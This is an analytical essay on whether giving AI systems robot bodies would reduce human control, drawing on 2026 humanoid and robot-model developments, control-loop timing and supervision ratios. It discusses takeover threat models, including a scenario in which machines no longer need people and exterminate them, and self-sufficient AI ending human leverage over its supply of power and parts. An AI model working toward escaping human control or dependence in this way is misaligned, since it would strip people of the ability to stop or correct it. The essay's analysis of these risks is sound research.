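# Whether to give AI systems bodies, and whether embodiment would reduce human control

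## What is meant by embodiment, autonomy and control

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts on the physical world through a device it controls, such as a robot arm, a car or a humanoid robot. Companies and university laboratories are building it in many forms. Critics argue that an AI system with a body would be harder to direct, correct and switch off than one that only runs on a server, and some want this work to stop.

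Christopher Butler (2025), in *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, argues that people must not give AI bodies. He starts from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one branch of the scenario, machines eventually no longer need people and exterminate them. Butler thinks this ending depends on robots. In his view, a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that outdoes people in the depth, speed and clarity of its thought, could copy itself unstoppably once it could also move about the world. He wants people to contain it and keep control of the kill-switch.

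Companies are already giving AI systems bodies. In July 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that can operate a humanoid robot's whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes an example in which someone asks the robot to put a watering can into a bin on a bottom shelf, and it walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it over and sets it down. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, BMW says that a humanoid from the Californian company Figure moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts during a ten-month factory pilot. The same article reports that the company 1X is taking pre-orders for a household humanoid, NEO, at $20,000.

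### Degrees of embodiment

*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a panel at an automotive engineering congress, offers non-specialists the rule of thumb that embodied AI is AI that can do something physical. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places it in the overlap between classical robots, many of which cannot reason and plan, and AI agents, many of which have no body. Perlo and colleagues also concede that the term is partly marketing, used to set recent products apart from ordinary robotics. Most of what people call robots may well not count as embodied AI. The International Federation of Robotics put the number of industrial robots at work in 2025 at five million, but that total does not show how many of them use recent AI models.

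AI systems vary in how much of a body they have. A text model has none. It takes in and returns words, and a person carries out any action that follows. A software agent acts on its own, but only through computers and networks, by sending messages or running code. A system with cameras and microphones can watch a warehouse floor but cannot lift a box. A teleoperated robot has both sensors and motors, but a person at a distance decides how it moves. Other robots act on their own, such as the Figure humanoid that tidied living rooms and made beds in homes it had never entered before. The most fully embodied system would be a robot that also maintains itself. Robot vacuum cleaners already return to their chargers, but robots that make and install their own replacement joints are still only forecast.

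Researchers disagree about where on this scale embodiment begins. Mossbridge's *Making High-Level AI Design Decisions Explicit Using a "Binary Stream" System-Designation Approach* (2024) is a checklist of ten choices that AI designers tend to make without noticing. She counts a system as embodied if it has continuous access to information about its own state, such as its battery charge or processor load. She writes that senses without motors are enough, as with a paralysed human being. A program that only monitors the load on its own server could therefore qualify, whereas Li and colleagues would call it software. A definition based on motors suits concerns about collisions, while one based on access to internal state suits concerns that a machine might come to look after itself.

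How embodied an AI system is depends more on what it is connected to than on the model itself. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google planning model that calls a robot's movement controls the same way it calls a web search, as a tool that a developer has listed for it. It can hand the motor work to another AI model or to a human teleoperator. A model that wasn't designed for robots can also do some of this. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on a contest with simulated household robots, describes how one team gave 14 of the tasks to an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, because it could solve some that the team's own trained robot controller could not. Real kitchens are harder than simulated ones, but the same model had been a software agent until it was given a robot's controls.

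### From an instruction to a movement

Robots that act alone increasingly run on robot foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data to turn images and instructions into robot actions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) explains how one of these models, published by the company Physical Intelligence in April 2026, works. When a person says "clean the kitchen", a high-level model uses images of the scene to write a smaller instruction, such as "open the fridge door". Because words leave out details that matter for controlling the gripper, an image generator can then draw the view each camera should have a few seconds later, with the gripper on the handle. The main network, which has about five billion parameters, takes in the instructions and any generated images, together with up to four camera views, a few seconds of visual memory and the current position of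 every joint. A smaller part of the network, the "action expert", starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a plan of 50 tiny movements, which is one second of motion on a robot that takes 50 commands a second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps while the network computes the next plan, and a simple controller drives the motors towards each target position.

People give their instructions to the high-level model, and nobody reads the joint positions before the arm moves. But a person can write the smaller instructions in the model's place and talk the robot through an unfamiliar job step by step, as the Physical Intelligence team did with a sweet potato and an air fryer. People can then train the high-level model on that coaching so that the robot does the job without it.

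Unlike an animal, the network is also not tied to one body. Ai and colleagues had it fold a T-shirt with a pair of longer, heavier arms for which they had no laundry data, and it did as well as experienced teleoperators did on their first attempts. Parada says Google's smaller model needs a few hours to adapt to a new two-armed robot.

### Two meanings of autonomy

In AI and robotics, as Totschnig observed in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), "autonomy" generally means the capacity to operate without human guidance, and those who use the word this way assume that the system has a fixed goal. Philosophers usually mean something stronger, the capacity to decide for oneself what one's goal will be. Here, operational autonomy means the capacity to carry out, without human intervention, a task that people have set, and goal autonomy means the capacity to set one's own ends, as opposed to choosing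 means to ends that people have set.

Operational autonomy is a matter of degree, and engineers can measure it. Assembly-line robots have little because, as Totschnig notes, they work reliably only in surroundings that people have meticulously prepared. Figure's humanoid has more. In September 2026 the company reported that its robots, running a model called Helix 2.5, had completed 56% of their attempts at three household chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9% for a comparable model without pretraining on human behaviour. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that nobody has yet independently reviewed these figures.

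Greater operational autonomy does not imply goal autonomy. The contrary argument, which often goes unstated, is that robots are becoming more autonomous, autonomous beings pursue their own ends, and so robots will come to pursue their own ends. The first premise is true of operational autonomy and the second only of goal autonomy, so the conclusion does not follow. If Figure's success rate rose from 56% to 100%, its robots would make beds without help in every home, but we would have no more reason than before to think they had chosen that task themselves.

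The word "autonomy" is confusing partly because it keeps its human associations when applied to machines. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, contrast its descriptive technical use with its normative use for human beings. Calling a vacuum cleaner autonomous means that it moves without anyone pushing it, whereas calling a woman autonomous is roughly a claim about how others ought to treat her.

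More operational autonomy can go with more obedience. The Physical Intelligence team asked a robot running its π0.7 model to put the rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes and the dishes in the rubbish, the reverse of what its training data showed. Older models tended to ignore such requests and repeat the behaviour in their training data, while π0.7 followed them much more often. π0.7 also generates smaller instructions for itself during a task, such as "open the fridge door", but this is not goal autonomy, because the instructions serve a goal that a person chose, such as a clean kitchen.

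Goal autonomy may still be possible, but anyone who predicts it needs a separate reason. The reason most relevant to bodies is the theory that a machine with bodily needs would acquire goals from them. In *Limits of Autonomy*, however, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) calls robots that determine their own behaviour "probably a total anthropomorphic myth".

People can also lose control of a system that lacks goal autonomy, such as a car that nobody can stop. In a chapter on autonomous AI, Wheeler distinguishes the kind of autonomy that dystopian scenarios require from a milder kind, found in self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, where people hand over significant control within some domain.

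### What control consists of

Human control is people's ability to predict a system, direct it, stop or correct it, and withhold what it needs. These can fail separately, as 1X's NEO, a household robot 168 centimetres tall and weighing 30 kilograms, helps to illustrate. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO will do only basic chores alone at first. For anything else, the owner can book a session with an "expert", a 1X employee in the United States who steers the robot through a virtual-reality headset. The owner must approve the expert's access by voice or telephone, and rings of light on the robot's head change colour while a person is steering. In an early press trial, a human operator controlled NEO as it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

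The following failures are imaginary. An owner who could no longer predict NEO would ask it to tidy the kitchen without knowing whether it would put the bread knife in the drawer that the children use. The coloured rings help a little with prediction by showing who is steering the robot. Bryson reports a pilot study in which making a robot more transparent improved people's understanding of it and also raised their sense of human control, though people's sense of control can change independently of their actual control. An owner who could no longer direct NEO would ask for folded towels and get something else, or find the robot in a bedroom that she had marked as off limits. If she could not stop it, it would carry on after she told it to halt. If she could stop it but not correct it, it would make the same mistake the next morning.

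Withholding what a robot needs works even if the robot doesn't obey commands. NEO needs electricity, spare parts and, for unfamiliar jobs, an expert operating it through a headset. Without power, it stops within hours, whatever its software is doing. Its owner would have nothing to withhold only if NEO could find its own electricity, repair itself and work without the expert. Withholding is therefore the owner's last means of control, but it is too slow to help when a robot is falling on someone.

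It also matters who has control, because a robot may be fully under human control but only partly under its owner's. 1X, for example, has initially blocked all cooking, a choice made by the company rather than the buyer. During an expert session, a stranger moves the robot's arms.

Finally, a tool is a system that serves only ends set by its users and that they can stop using whenever they choose. A machine with goal autonomy would fail the first condition, because it would serve other ends. A machine with no goals of its own would fail the second if its users could not bring themselves to stop using it, even if the machine itself had not changed. Not every manufacturer aims to make tools. Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA* reports that Adcock, Figure's founder, has said his company is creating a new species, though that may be salesmanship.

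### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms the claim that bodies reduce human control can be set out in full. It rests on five separate mechanisms:

1. A body has to respond to events within fractions of a second, so the machine makes decisions that people would otherwise make or check.
2. A moving machine is harder to stop safely than a program, since halting it can itself do damage.
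3. A machine that has to keep itself charged and in repair has needs, and those needs could give it ends of its own.
4. People grow attached to machines that move and respond like living things, and become reluctant to overrule them or switch them off.
5. AI systems now depend on human labour for their electricity, chips and repairs, and robots that could do this work would end the dependence.

Therefore, giving AI systems bodies reduces human control over them.

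Experiments and accident records can already test the premises about speed, stopping and attachment, because these concern machines that exist. The premise about needs is theoretical. Present robots can monitor their batteries, but whether anything that counts as a goal could develop from that is a question for theories of life and mind. The premise about labour is a forecast. It requires self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough robots and industry to maintain and copy themselves if all humans vanished. Those robots would have to run chip factories, and a robot that fails at 44% of its household chores is far from able to do that.

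Each of these premises would support the conclusion to some extent even if the other four were false. Refuting the one about bodily needs, for example, would not weaken the one about stopping, and evidence that people become fond of their robots does not show that robots will one day run the mines. The premises also differ in how much control would be lost. A robot that is slow to stop may injure someone, but if AI no longer depended on human labour, everyone would at once lose the power to withhold that labour.

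Butler relies mostly on the premise about labour. The machines in his scenario are dangerous because they no longer need people, and he takes their goal autonomy from the forecast, which supposes a self-determining superintelligence. He acknowledges that his case for refusing to give AI systems bodies depends on the forecasters being right. Yet his proposed ban would also cover today's machines, including self-driving cars, which he concedes may seem safer than human drivers. To justify the ban, he needs either the premises that already apply to those cars or a reason to think that waiting until the forecast looks more likely would be too late.

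The conclusion also depends on a comparison between AI systems with and without bodies, which is missing from the five premises. A body reduces control only if an AI system without one could not get the same results by other means, such as paying people to act for it or breaking into other people's machines.

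## Why people want to give AI systems bodies

People who build embodied AI have two main reasons. Some hold the theory that a machine cannot become properly intelligent without a body. Others want machines that can do physical work, since much of the world's work is physical. These reasons need separate tests, because someone who rejects the theory may still want a robot to empty the dishwasher. The theory matters to the dispute over control because a ban on bodies would hold back AI in general only if the theory is right.

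### The theory that intelligence needs a body

In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing considered building a thinking machine by replacing each part of a man with machinery. The machine would have television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and mechanical hands. Turing expected it to be immense, even if its electronic brain stayed in one place and controlled the body from a distance. It would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, and he thought this would put ordinary citizens in serious danger. He added that it would still have no experience of food, sex or sport.

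Turing thought this was probably the sure way to produce a thinking machine, but much too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to see what a brain could do with almost no body, having at most sight, speech and hearing. He listed games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics as things such a brain might usefully think about. Learning languages would be the most impressive of these, he wrote, because it is the most human, but he doubted that a machine with so few senses and no way to move around could do it.

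He was too pessimistic about language, which today's models have learned largely from text. But his report contains both sides of the present dispute, since he thought a body would help a machine learn and would also make it a danger to people. He left the body out mostly for practical reasons, and did not claim to have shown that intelligence was possible without one.

In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for giving AI systems bodies. Many robot builders at the time followed the example of Shakey, a wheeled robot of the late 1960s that built a symbolic description of a room, used it to make a plan, and then carried out the plan. Brooks thought they should have started with sensing and moving. Evolution took a very long time to produce animals that could do both well, and language and chess followed comparatively quickly. He inferred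 that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence and the foundation for the rest. A body would also help researchers find their mistakes, because a robot that has to cross a real office exposes errors that a simulation can hide.

His alternative, which he published in 1986, was the subsumption architecture. The engineer adds layers one at a time, and each layer produces a complete behaviour. In Allen, Brooks's first robot of this kind, the lowest layer only avoided collisions, by halting or turning the robot when its sonar detected something close. Once that worked, a second layer made the robot wander by choosing a random direction about every ten seconds. This layer could ignore obstacles because the first one was still running. A third layer looked for distant open space and replaced the random direction with one that led there.

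The layers all receive sensor readings at the same time and run in parallel, with no central program coordinating them. A higher layer influences a lower one only by blocking or replacing its signals. If somebody steps in front of the robot as it heads for a doorway, the exploring layer still points to the doorway, but the collision layer turns the robot aside without waiting for a new plan.

One example is Herbert, a robot that wandered around the laboratory's offices collecting empty soda cans. "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990) explains that the part of Herbert that found cans drove the robot until its arm was lined up with one, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's own layer monitored the wheels and started reaching when they stopped turning. Herbert therefore needed no stored description of the desk or the can, which is what Brooks meant when he said that the world is its own best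 model. This approach also gave him an answer to how a machine's symbols come to mean anything. He thought sensing should lead directly to action, so that whatever the robot registers is already tied to the world.

The approach produced robots that reacted quickly in ordinary rooms, which earlier robots had rarely managed. But as engineers added layers, they found it hard to control which behaviour took priority, and a robot with little memory and no symbols had no obvious way to understand language. Brooks had promised a foundation for human-like intelligence, but nobody succeeded in building that intelligence on it.

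The technology writer Kevin Kelly distinguishes two versions of the theory in *The Need For a Body*, an undated post on his blog, The Technium. In the stronger version, an AI system needs a body for as long as it operates. It learns what is happening now from a constant stream of sensations, and having to act in real time forces it to anticipate and predict. Without this experience, Kelly thinks, it will not grasp gravity, distance or cause and effect, which a toddler understands. The body could be a vehicle, a building or thousands of sensors spread over many machines.

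In the weaker version, a machine needs a body to learn how the world works, but can then pass on what it has learned to systems without one. Kelly prefers the stronger version, which he says is a minority view. His main reason is that he doubts a human mind would stay sane for long without a body. That seems a poor guide to machines, since a person who lost his body would lose something his mind had always relied on, while a language model never had one. Kelly also thinks many AI systems may not need bodies. He believes those that work closely with people probably will, because common sense about the physical world will make them more useful.

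### What models trained mostly on text and images can do

Google built its robot models in the opposite order to what Brooks recommended. It started with Gemini 2.0, a general model that already handled language and images, then trained it further on robot data. In Google's *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*, a member of the team recalls asking a robot to slam dunk a toy basketball. The robot had no training on basketball or on that toy, but it succeeded on its first try. The robot data had taught it to move its arms, but the idea of a slam dunk almost certainly came from the general model's earlier training.

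The same order appears in how the robots operate. Google's planning model leaves motor control to a separate model. Hansen and Xu explain that the planner can keep working while the robot moves, so the robot does not have to stop to plan as Shakey did. But a planner that learned from words and pictures still directs the robot, an arrangement Brooks wanted to abolish.

By October 2026 a general-purpose model could do some of this without a specialist robot model. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini 4 Argon controlled Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm, as it learned to step on the pedal of a bin and throw away soda cans. Argon first wrote a physics simulation of the bin, including its moving parts, to practise in. Rao also reports that Argon can control robots without any examples of the task, and that it scored 87% on ERQA, a test of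 physical and spatial reasoning, higher than any other leading model. GPT-6 Astra's successes in the contest with simulated household robots also suggest that general-purpose models can control robots.

These are mostly the companies' own results, and answering questions about a scene is much easier than acting in it. Even so, they count heavily against the stronger version of Kelly's argument. He expected a system without a body to lack any grasp of cause and effect, but a model that can work out that pressing a pedal will lift a lid has at least a usable grasp of it. The model gained that without years of living in a body, whatever effect connecting it to Spot had.

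The scaffolding version is harder to refute, because general-purpose models may have been trained on a good deal of robot footage and, more importantly, were trained on text and pictures made by people with bodies. A model trained on thousands of accounts of dropped glasses has learned about gravity from people who have experienced it. So intelligence may have to begin with a body, but that body could be ours. In that case, people have already done much of the learning that Turing wanted a machine to do by roaming the countryside, and AI developers can use it without giving a machine a body.

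The models remain much weaker at physical skill. When Parada announced Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, she acknowledged that the robots still had to become faster and that their hands were less dexterous than human hands. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported that, by DeepMind's own figures, the robots were still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. The demonstration video did not show general competence, because Google had trained the model specifically for the tasks shown, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) says that a strong wind can knock a state-of-the-art humanoid off balance. Brady is among the people credited on Gemini Robotics 2, so the three have no obvious motive to disparage the technology.

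Brooks therefore looks half right. He said that sensing and moving were the hard part, and four decades later a model that can explain how to tie a bow still struggles to control robotic fingers well enough to tie one. But he also said that the rest of intelligence had to be built on sensing and moving, and language models have acquired a great deal of it without that foundation. They may still reach some limit that only physical experience can overcome. Anyone who expects this should specify the limit, because the earlier candidates, common sense about objects and the understanding of language, have not held up well.

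Some people defend the theory by changing what they mean by intelligence. Sexton (2025), in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, reports an argument that artificial general intelligence must include embodied AI, and so will not arrive until robots match people's spatial understanding and motor skills. This is reasonable if "general" means able to do everything a person can do, since physical tasks such as laying bricks require a body. But the claim is then true by definition, and it gives no reason to think that a system without a body would be worse at mathematics, programming or persuasion, the abilities that matter if the worry is that an AI system will outwit people.

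### What robots are useful for

The practical case for bodies holds even if the theory is wrong, because a language model cannot lift a patient out of bed, however good it becomes. It is harder to say how much of the benefit would come from embodied AI in particular. Rachman and colleagues note that most of the roughly five million industrial robots in use are single-purpose machines that repeat tasks such as spray-painting cars or assembling circuit boards. According to Sexton, Amazon had more than 750,000 robots in its warehouses in 2024, ranging from flat wheeled machines that carry shelves to arms that sort products. Robots are evidently worth having, but many of these machines need little of the new AI, and a restriction aimed at robot foundation models could leave them unaffected.

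The new models are supposed to make robots more adaptable. Most robots follow a narrow programmed sequence or need a teleoperator, and engineers have found it very hard to transfer a skill from one machine to another. Adapting Google's smaller model to a new two-armed robot typically takes fewer than 200 examples, according to Parada. A factory that often changes its products could use such a robot where programming an old one would cost more than it saved. The humanoid shape is also practical, because people have built homes and workplaces to suit the way they reach, bend and balance.

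The clearest trials so far have been in car factories. A Figure robot moved sheet metal for BMW, and Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 has worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 ran on Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026). Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the robot did a job called kitting, in which it took metal brackets out of boxes of loose parts and put them on trays in the order each vehicle required. It corrected gaps without help. Google reports a 96% success rate, which nobody outside the company has verified.

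Whether 96% is good enough depends on how often the robot acts and how much harm an error does. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that behaves as intended 99% of the time, and makes 10,000 movements a day, still makes 100 mistakes. With a 96% success rate on each movement, it would make 400. On a production line, a person can add a missing bracket to a tray, but employing somebody to check every tray reduces the labour saved. The last few percentage points may also be the slowest to gain. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says that Kanishka Rao of DeepMind expects closing the remaining 4% to be difficult. According to the same report, Parada said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy at particular jobs and competence at a wide range of them. That is a problem for the practical case, because the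 new robots' main advantage over the old ones is the range of jobs they can do.

Google's laboratory results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Infobae reports that the new model succeeded 30% to 100% more often than earlier versions and worked 20% to 30% faster on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs and moving liquid with a pipette. These are relative gains, so they don't show how often the robot succeeds. A robot that goes from succeeding at one attempt in five to two in five has improved by 100%, but it still fails too often to work unsupervised.

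Dangerous work is perhaps the most attractive use of robots, since the alternative is to send a person. Four-legged robots now inspect oil refineries, though Rachman and colleagues describe them as in early production. A robot that walks around and looks at gauges doesn't need hands, which are the hardest problem, and if it breaks down, the refinery loses a machine and nobody is hurt. To show that the robot makes the work safer, an operator would need to count how many fewer trips people make into hazardous areas, after including trips to retrieve the robot. The operator would also need to count the leaks the robot misses that a human inspector would have noticed.

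Care for the elderly has the strongest moral appeal, but it is the furthest from being ready. Rachman and colleagues imagine public care homes in 2036, when populations have aged faster than many countries can cope with. In their scenario, humanoid robots bring coffee, change sheets and collect laundry, which gives the human staff time to talk to residents. So far, developers have made early attempts at medical assistants and companions for lonely people. Figure's household robots are the closest to the general helper in the scenario, but they fail at nearly half their chores. A care home could not rely on them to deliver pills, because an error that would delay a factory by a few seconds could kill a frail person.

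Care home managers could let staff spend the time that robots save with residents, as the scenario assumes, or they could employ fewer staff. The choice would probably depend on their budgets. Sexton is hopeful about such choices. He argues that the amount of work to be done isn't fixed, that the United States is short of housing, energy, manufacturing and health care, and that robots working alongside people could supply more of them. He grants that nobody can be sure AI will only assist workers and never replace them.

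The value of all this therefore depends on forecasts. Rachman and colleagues report that Jie Tan, a director of robotics at DeepMind, recently said he expected robots in people's daily lives within five to ten years. Three years earlier, he would have said probably not in his lifetime. Such a large change of mind from someone in the field is some evidence of fast progress, but it also suggests that his forecasts are not very stable. Sexton recalls that self-driving cars were always said to be five years away. They were easy to train for normal traffic, but strange drivers and extreme weather are not that rare over the life of a car. Household robots will face rare cases too, such as two people choking at the same time. Sexton thinks the consequences will usually be milder than with cars, because a humanoid does not weigh thousands of pounds or move at the speed of traffic.

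### What forgoing bodies would cost

If intelligence needs no body, a society that decided against embodied AI would lose only the physical labour that AI could do. Language models would still write programs and answer questions, but people would have to keep making beds and inspecting refineries. In 2026 the loss would be limited to some factory pilots and a few robots in people's homes, and it would be smaller still if single-purpose machines were allowed. If Tan is right, the loss would be much larger by 2036 and would fall most heavily on people who need care and workers who do dangerous jobs.

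If Kelly's stronger version is right, AI would lack common sense for as long as a ban kept it out of the physical world. Butler could welcome that as a second benefit of his ban, while a researcher who hopes that AI will cure diseases would see it as a serious loss. On the scaffolding version, a ban would slow AI only if it came before machines had learned what bodies can teach them. After that, developers could copy the lessons into systems without bodies.

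The evidence so far suggests that AI can advance a long way without bodies. Robot builders therefore cannot defend their machines by saying that AI needs them to progress, and people who want to forbid bodies should not expect a ban to slow down the models that worry them. A ban would not stop those models from getting better at operating robots either. According to Infobae, Argon helped to develop Gemini Robotics 2.5 by generating thousands of simulations and investigating why tasks failed. A company could continue much of that work on its servers. Anyone who later broke or repealed the ban would still have to build the hardware, but the software to run it might already exist.

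## How acting in real time shifts decisions to the machine

A person can read an email that a software agent has drafted before it is sent, but can't check each of a walking robot's movements in advance. To stay upright, the robot has to make dozens of small corrections before a person could react to the first. How much control people lose depends on which decisions have to be made that fast.

### The control loop

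A robot's control software runs in a loop. Suppose a humanoid is carrying coffee down a care-home corridor when a resident steps out of her room. The robot senses by reading its cameras, balance sensors and joint angles. It estimates where its own body is, how fast it is moving and where the resident is. It plans where its feet and hands should go next, then moves by driving its motors. It then repeats these steps because the resident and the coffee have moved in the meantime.

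These stages run at different speeds. *LeVERB* (2025), a paper on humanoid control, points out that large models that understand language and images are too slow to keep a humanoid balanced. Engineers therefore put faster controllers underneath them. *HANDOFF* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates for one such arrangement on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints.

| Layer | What it does | How often it runs |
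|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | Splits an instruction into tasks | About once in 17 minutes |
| Vision-language model | Locates objects in camera images | Once in 10 seconds |
| Skill selector | Chooses body height and wrist positions | 1 to 50 times a second |
| Whole-body controller | Sets a target for every joint | 50 times a second |
| Motor control | Drives the joints towards their targets | 500 times a second |

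The upper layers pass down only ten numbers, which specify how fast to walk forwards and sideways, how fast to turn, how high to hold the body, and where to put each wrist. A person could supply those numbers instead of the model. But the whole-body controller turns them into 1,450 joint targets a second. Someone who needed one second to approve each target would take about 24 minutes to approve one second of movement.

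Other recent humanoids have similar layers. Figure's *Helix* (2025) describes a planner that ran seven to nine times a second and a motor network that ran 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes an added layer for balance and contact that runs 1,000 times a second. The robot in *WB-WAM* (2026) carries out a full second of movement before it makes a new plan, but lower layers keep adjusting its body and motors during that second.

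A person takes about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see. In that time, a controller that corrects the robot 100 times a second makes 25 corrections, and Figure's balance layer makes 250. The delay matters because a fall speeds up. Yang and colleagues train their controller partly on the capture point, which is roughly where the robot would have to step to come to rest. In the simplest model, which treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum, the distance from the supporting foot to the capture point grows in proportion to e^(t√(g/h)), where t is time, g is gravity and h is the height of the centre of mass. If h is one metre, that distance more than doubles in 250 milliseconds. By the time a supervisor had noticed a stumble, a short step might no longer be enough to correct it.

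A robot arm bolted to a bench can hold still for an hour while someone reviews its next move. But when people share its space, someone may reach across the bench before the arm finishes moving, and the approval will then be out of date.

People can also approve whole actions instead of single movements. Figure says that Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without human help, performing 61 separate actions, or about one every four seconds. An owner who took five seconds to approve each action would add five minutes to the job, and the robot would spend more than half its time waiting for her. She would keep control of every action, but the robot would save her little or no time.

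### Steering from a distance

Teleoperation lets a person choose where a robot goes, but the signals take time to travel. The Verge reported that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, puts the delay between a car and its remote staff at about 150 milliseconds from US centres and 250 from those abroad. Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* describes these as median one-way figures.

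If commands take as long to reach the car as its signals take to reach the operator, an operator in the United States who tried to drive it would see a hazard 150 milliseconds late, take 250 to react, and wait another 150 for the command to arrive. The total delay would be 550 milliseconds, or 750 for an operator abroad. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car would travel nearly 8 metres before it began to respond to the operator in the United States, and more than 10 before it began to respond to the one abroad.

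Waymo's staff advise its cars rather than drive them. In a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*, Waymo says they answer requests from the car's software, which can use or reject their advice. Network delay is also a problem for robot makers. Google DeepMind's model *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* runs on the robot itself because many robots have to work without that delay.

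Even a teleoperated humanoid has to make some decisions alone. An operator with a headset can choose where the robot's hand goes, but the robot's own controller has to keep it upright while her commands are in transit. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich treat network delay as a kind of neglect, because the robot must act without the operator's input whether she has looked away or her command has yet to arrive.

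### How many robots one person can supervise

Neglect is also the basis of a formula for how many robots one person can handle, which researchers call fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give it as:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long a person needs to correct it. If these are 30 minutes and 2 minutes, a supervisor can attend to 15 other robots while one works alone, so she can manage 16 in all. Each robot gets her attention for 2 minutes in every 32, or about 6% of the time.

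If better software doubles the neglect time to an hour, she can manage 31 robots, and each gets about 3% of her attention. Her employer could leave her with 16 and let her watch them more closely. But people usually buy robots to save labour, so greater operational autonomy will tend to reduce the attention each machine gets from a human.

The formula gives an upper limit for identical, independent robots. A supervisor with 16 robots has no time to spare, so if two need her at once, one has to wait. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* adds that interaction time grows with the number of robots, because she must work out which one needs her and remember what it was doing before she can solve its problem. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots in Olsen and Wood's simulated search tasks levelled off at about eight. In a simulated rescue task in *Plan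 or not* (2014), letting the robot plan raised the fan-out only from 1.66 to 2.30.

Driverless taxis have gone much further. Waymo (2026) says it has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports that the Chinese company WeRide went from 10 cars per operator to 40 in a year, though in Saudi Arabia it still had one operator for every three cars. These ratios don't measure fan-out, since some cars are parked and some staff are idle. But if Waymo's whole fleet were on the road, its staff could give each car an average of at most 84 seconds an hour. Outsiders can't calculate the neglect time because, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of the seven companies that Senator Ed Markey questioned would disclose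 how often remote staff intervene.

Particle.news reports that Waymo's staff advise a car only when it asks and do not passively watch live feeds. The software therefore decides when people get involved, as well as whether to follow their advice. This works for problems the software recognises. Olsen and Wood found that people in their experiments regularly redirected a robot before it got stuck, because they could see a dead end that the robot could not. Someone who only answers calls from 43 cars cannot do that. But supervisors who watch many machines at once become less engaged and lose track of what is happening, which *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes as the out-of-the-loop problem.

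Errors further limit how many robots one person can supervise. Rachman and colleagues' robot is right 99% of the time but still makes 100 mistakes a day, or about one every five minutes over an eight-hour shift. If each mistake took two minutes of a supervisor's time, she could manage only two such robots.

To manage 16 robots, she needs each one to work for half an hour at a time without her, so each can call on her only about 15 times a shift. The robot corrects the other 85 mistakes itself, or they are harmless, or nobody finds out about them. Across 16 robots, that is 1,360 mistakes a shift that she never deals with. Most may be no worse than a fumbled cup that the robot picks up again, but she cannot tell that from the calls. She would have to check recordings or watch a sample of the work.

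### Evidence from patient monitoring

If bodies shift decisions to machines, AI systems with bodies should have more authority to act than those without. Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027), in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, offer one test. They reviewed 93 papers, each describing a system for monitoring patients or helping people to live at home, and scored every system on a four-level scale:

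- A0: the system collects, passes on or predicts data, without supporting a decision.
- A1: it analyses, raises alerts or recommends, and people take any action.
- A2: it proposes, prepares or triggers an action that a person must authorise or supervise.
- A3: it acts without immediate human confirmation, within set rules.

Nine of the 16 systems with robot bodies reached A2 or A3, compared with 13 of the 77 others. The odds of reaching those levels were 6.33 times as high for the systems with bodies. If bodies and authority were unrelated, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about once in 500 times (p = 0.002).

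This is an association in one field, and designers may well give a machine a body because they already plan for it to act. A designer who wants a machine to hand things to a patient in bed needs a robot, while one who wants to warn a nurse needs only a screen. How Ragusa and colleagues chose their papers may also have affected the result. They counted a robot only if it belonged to a larger system connecting sensing and inference with monitoring, decisions or action, and they warn against applying the figures to healthcare robots in general.

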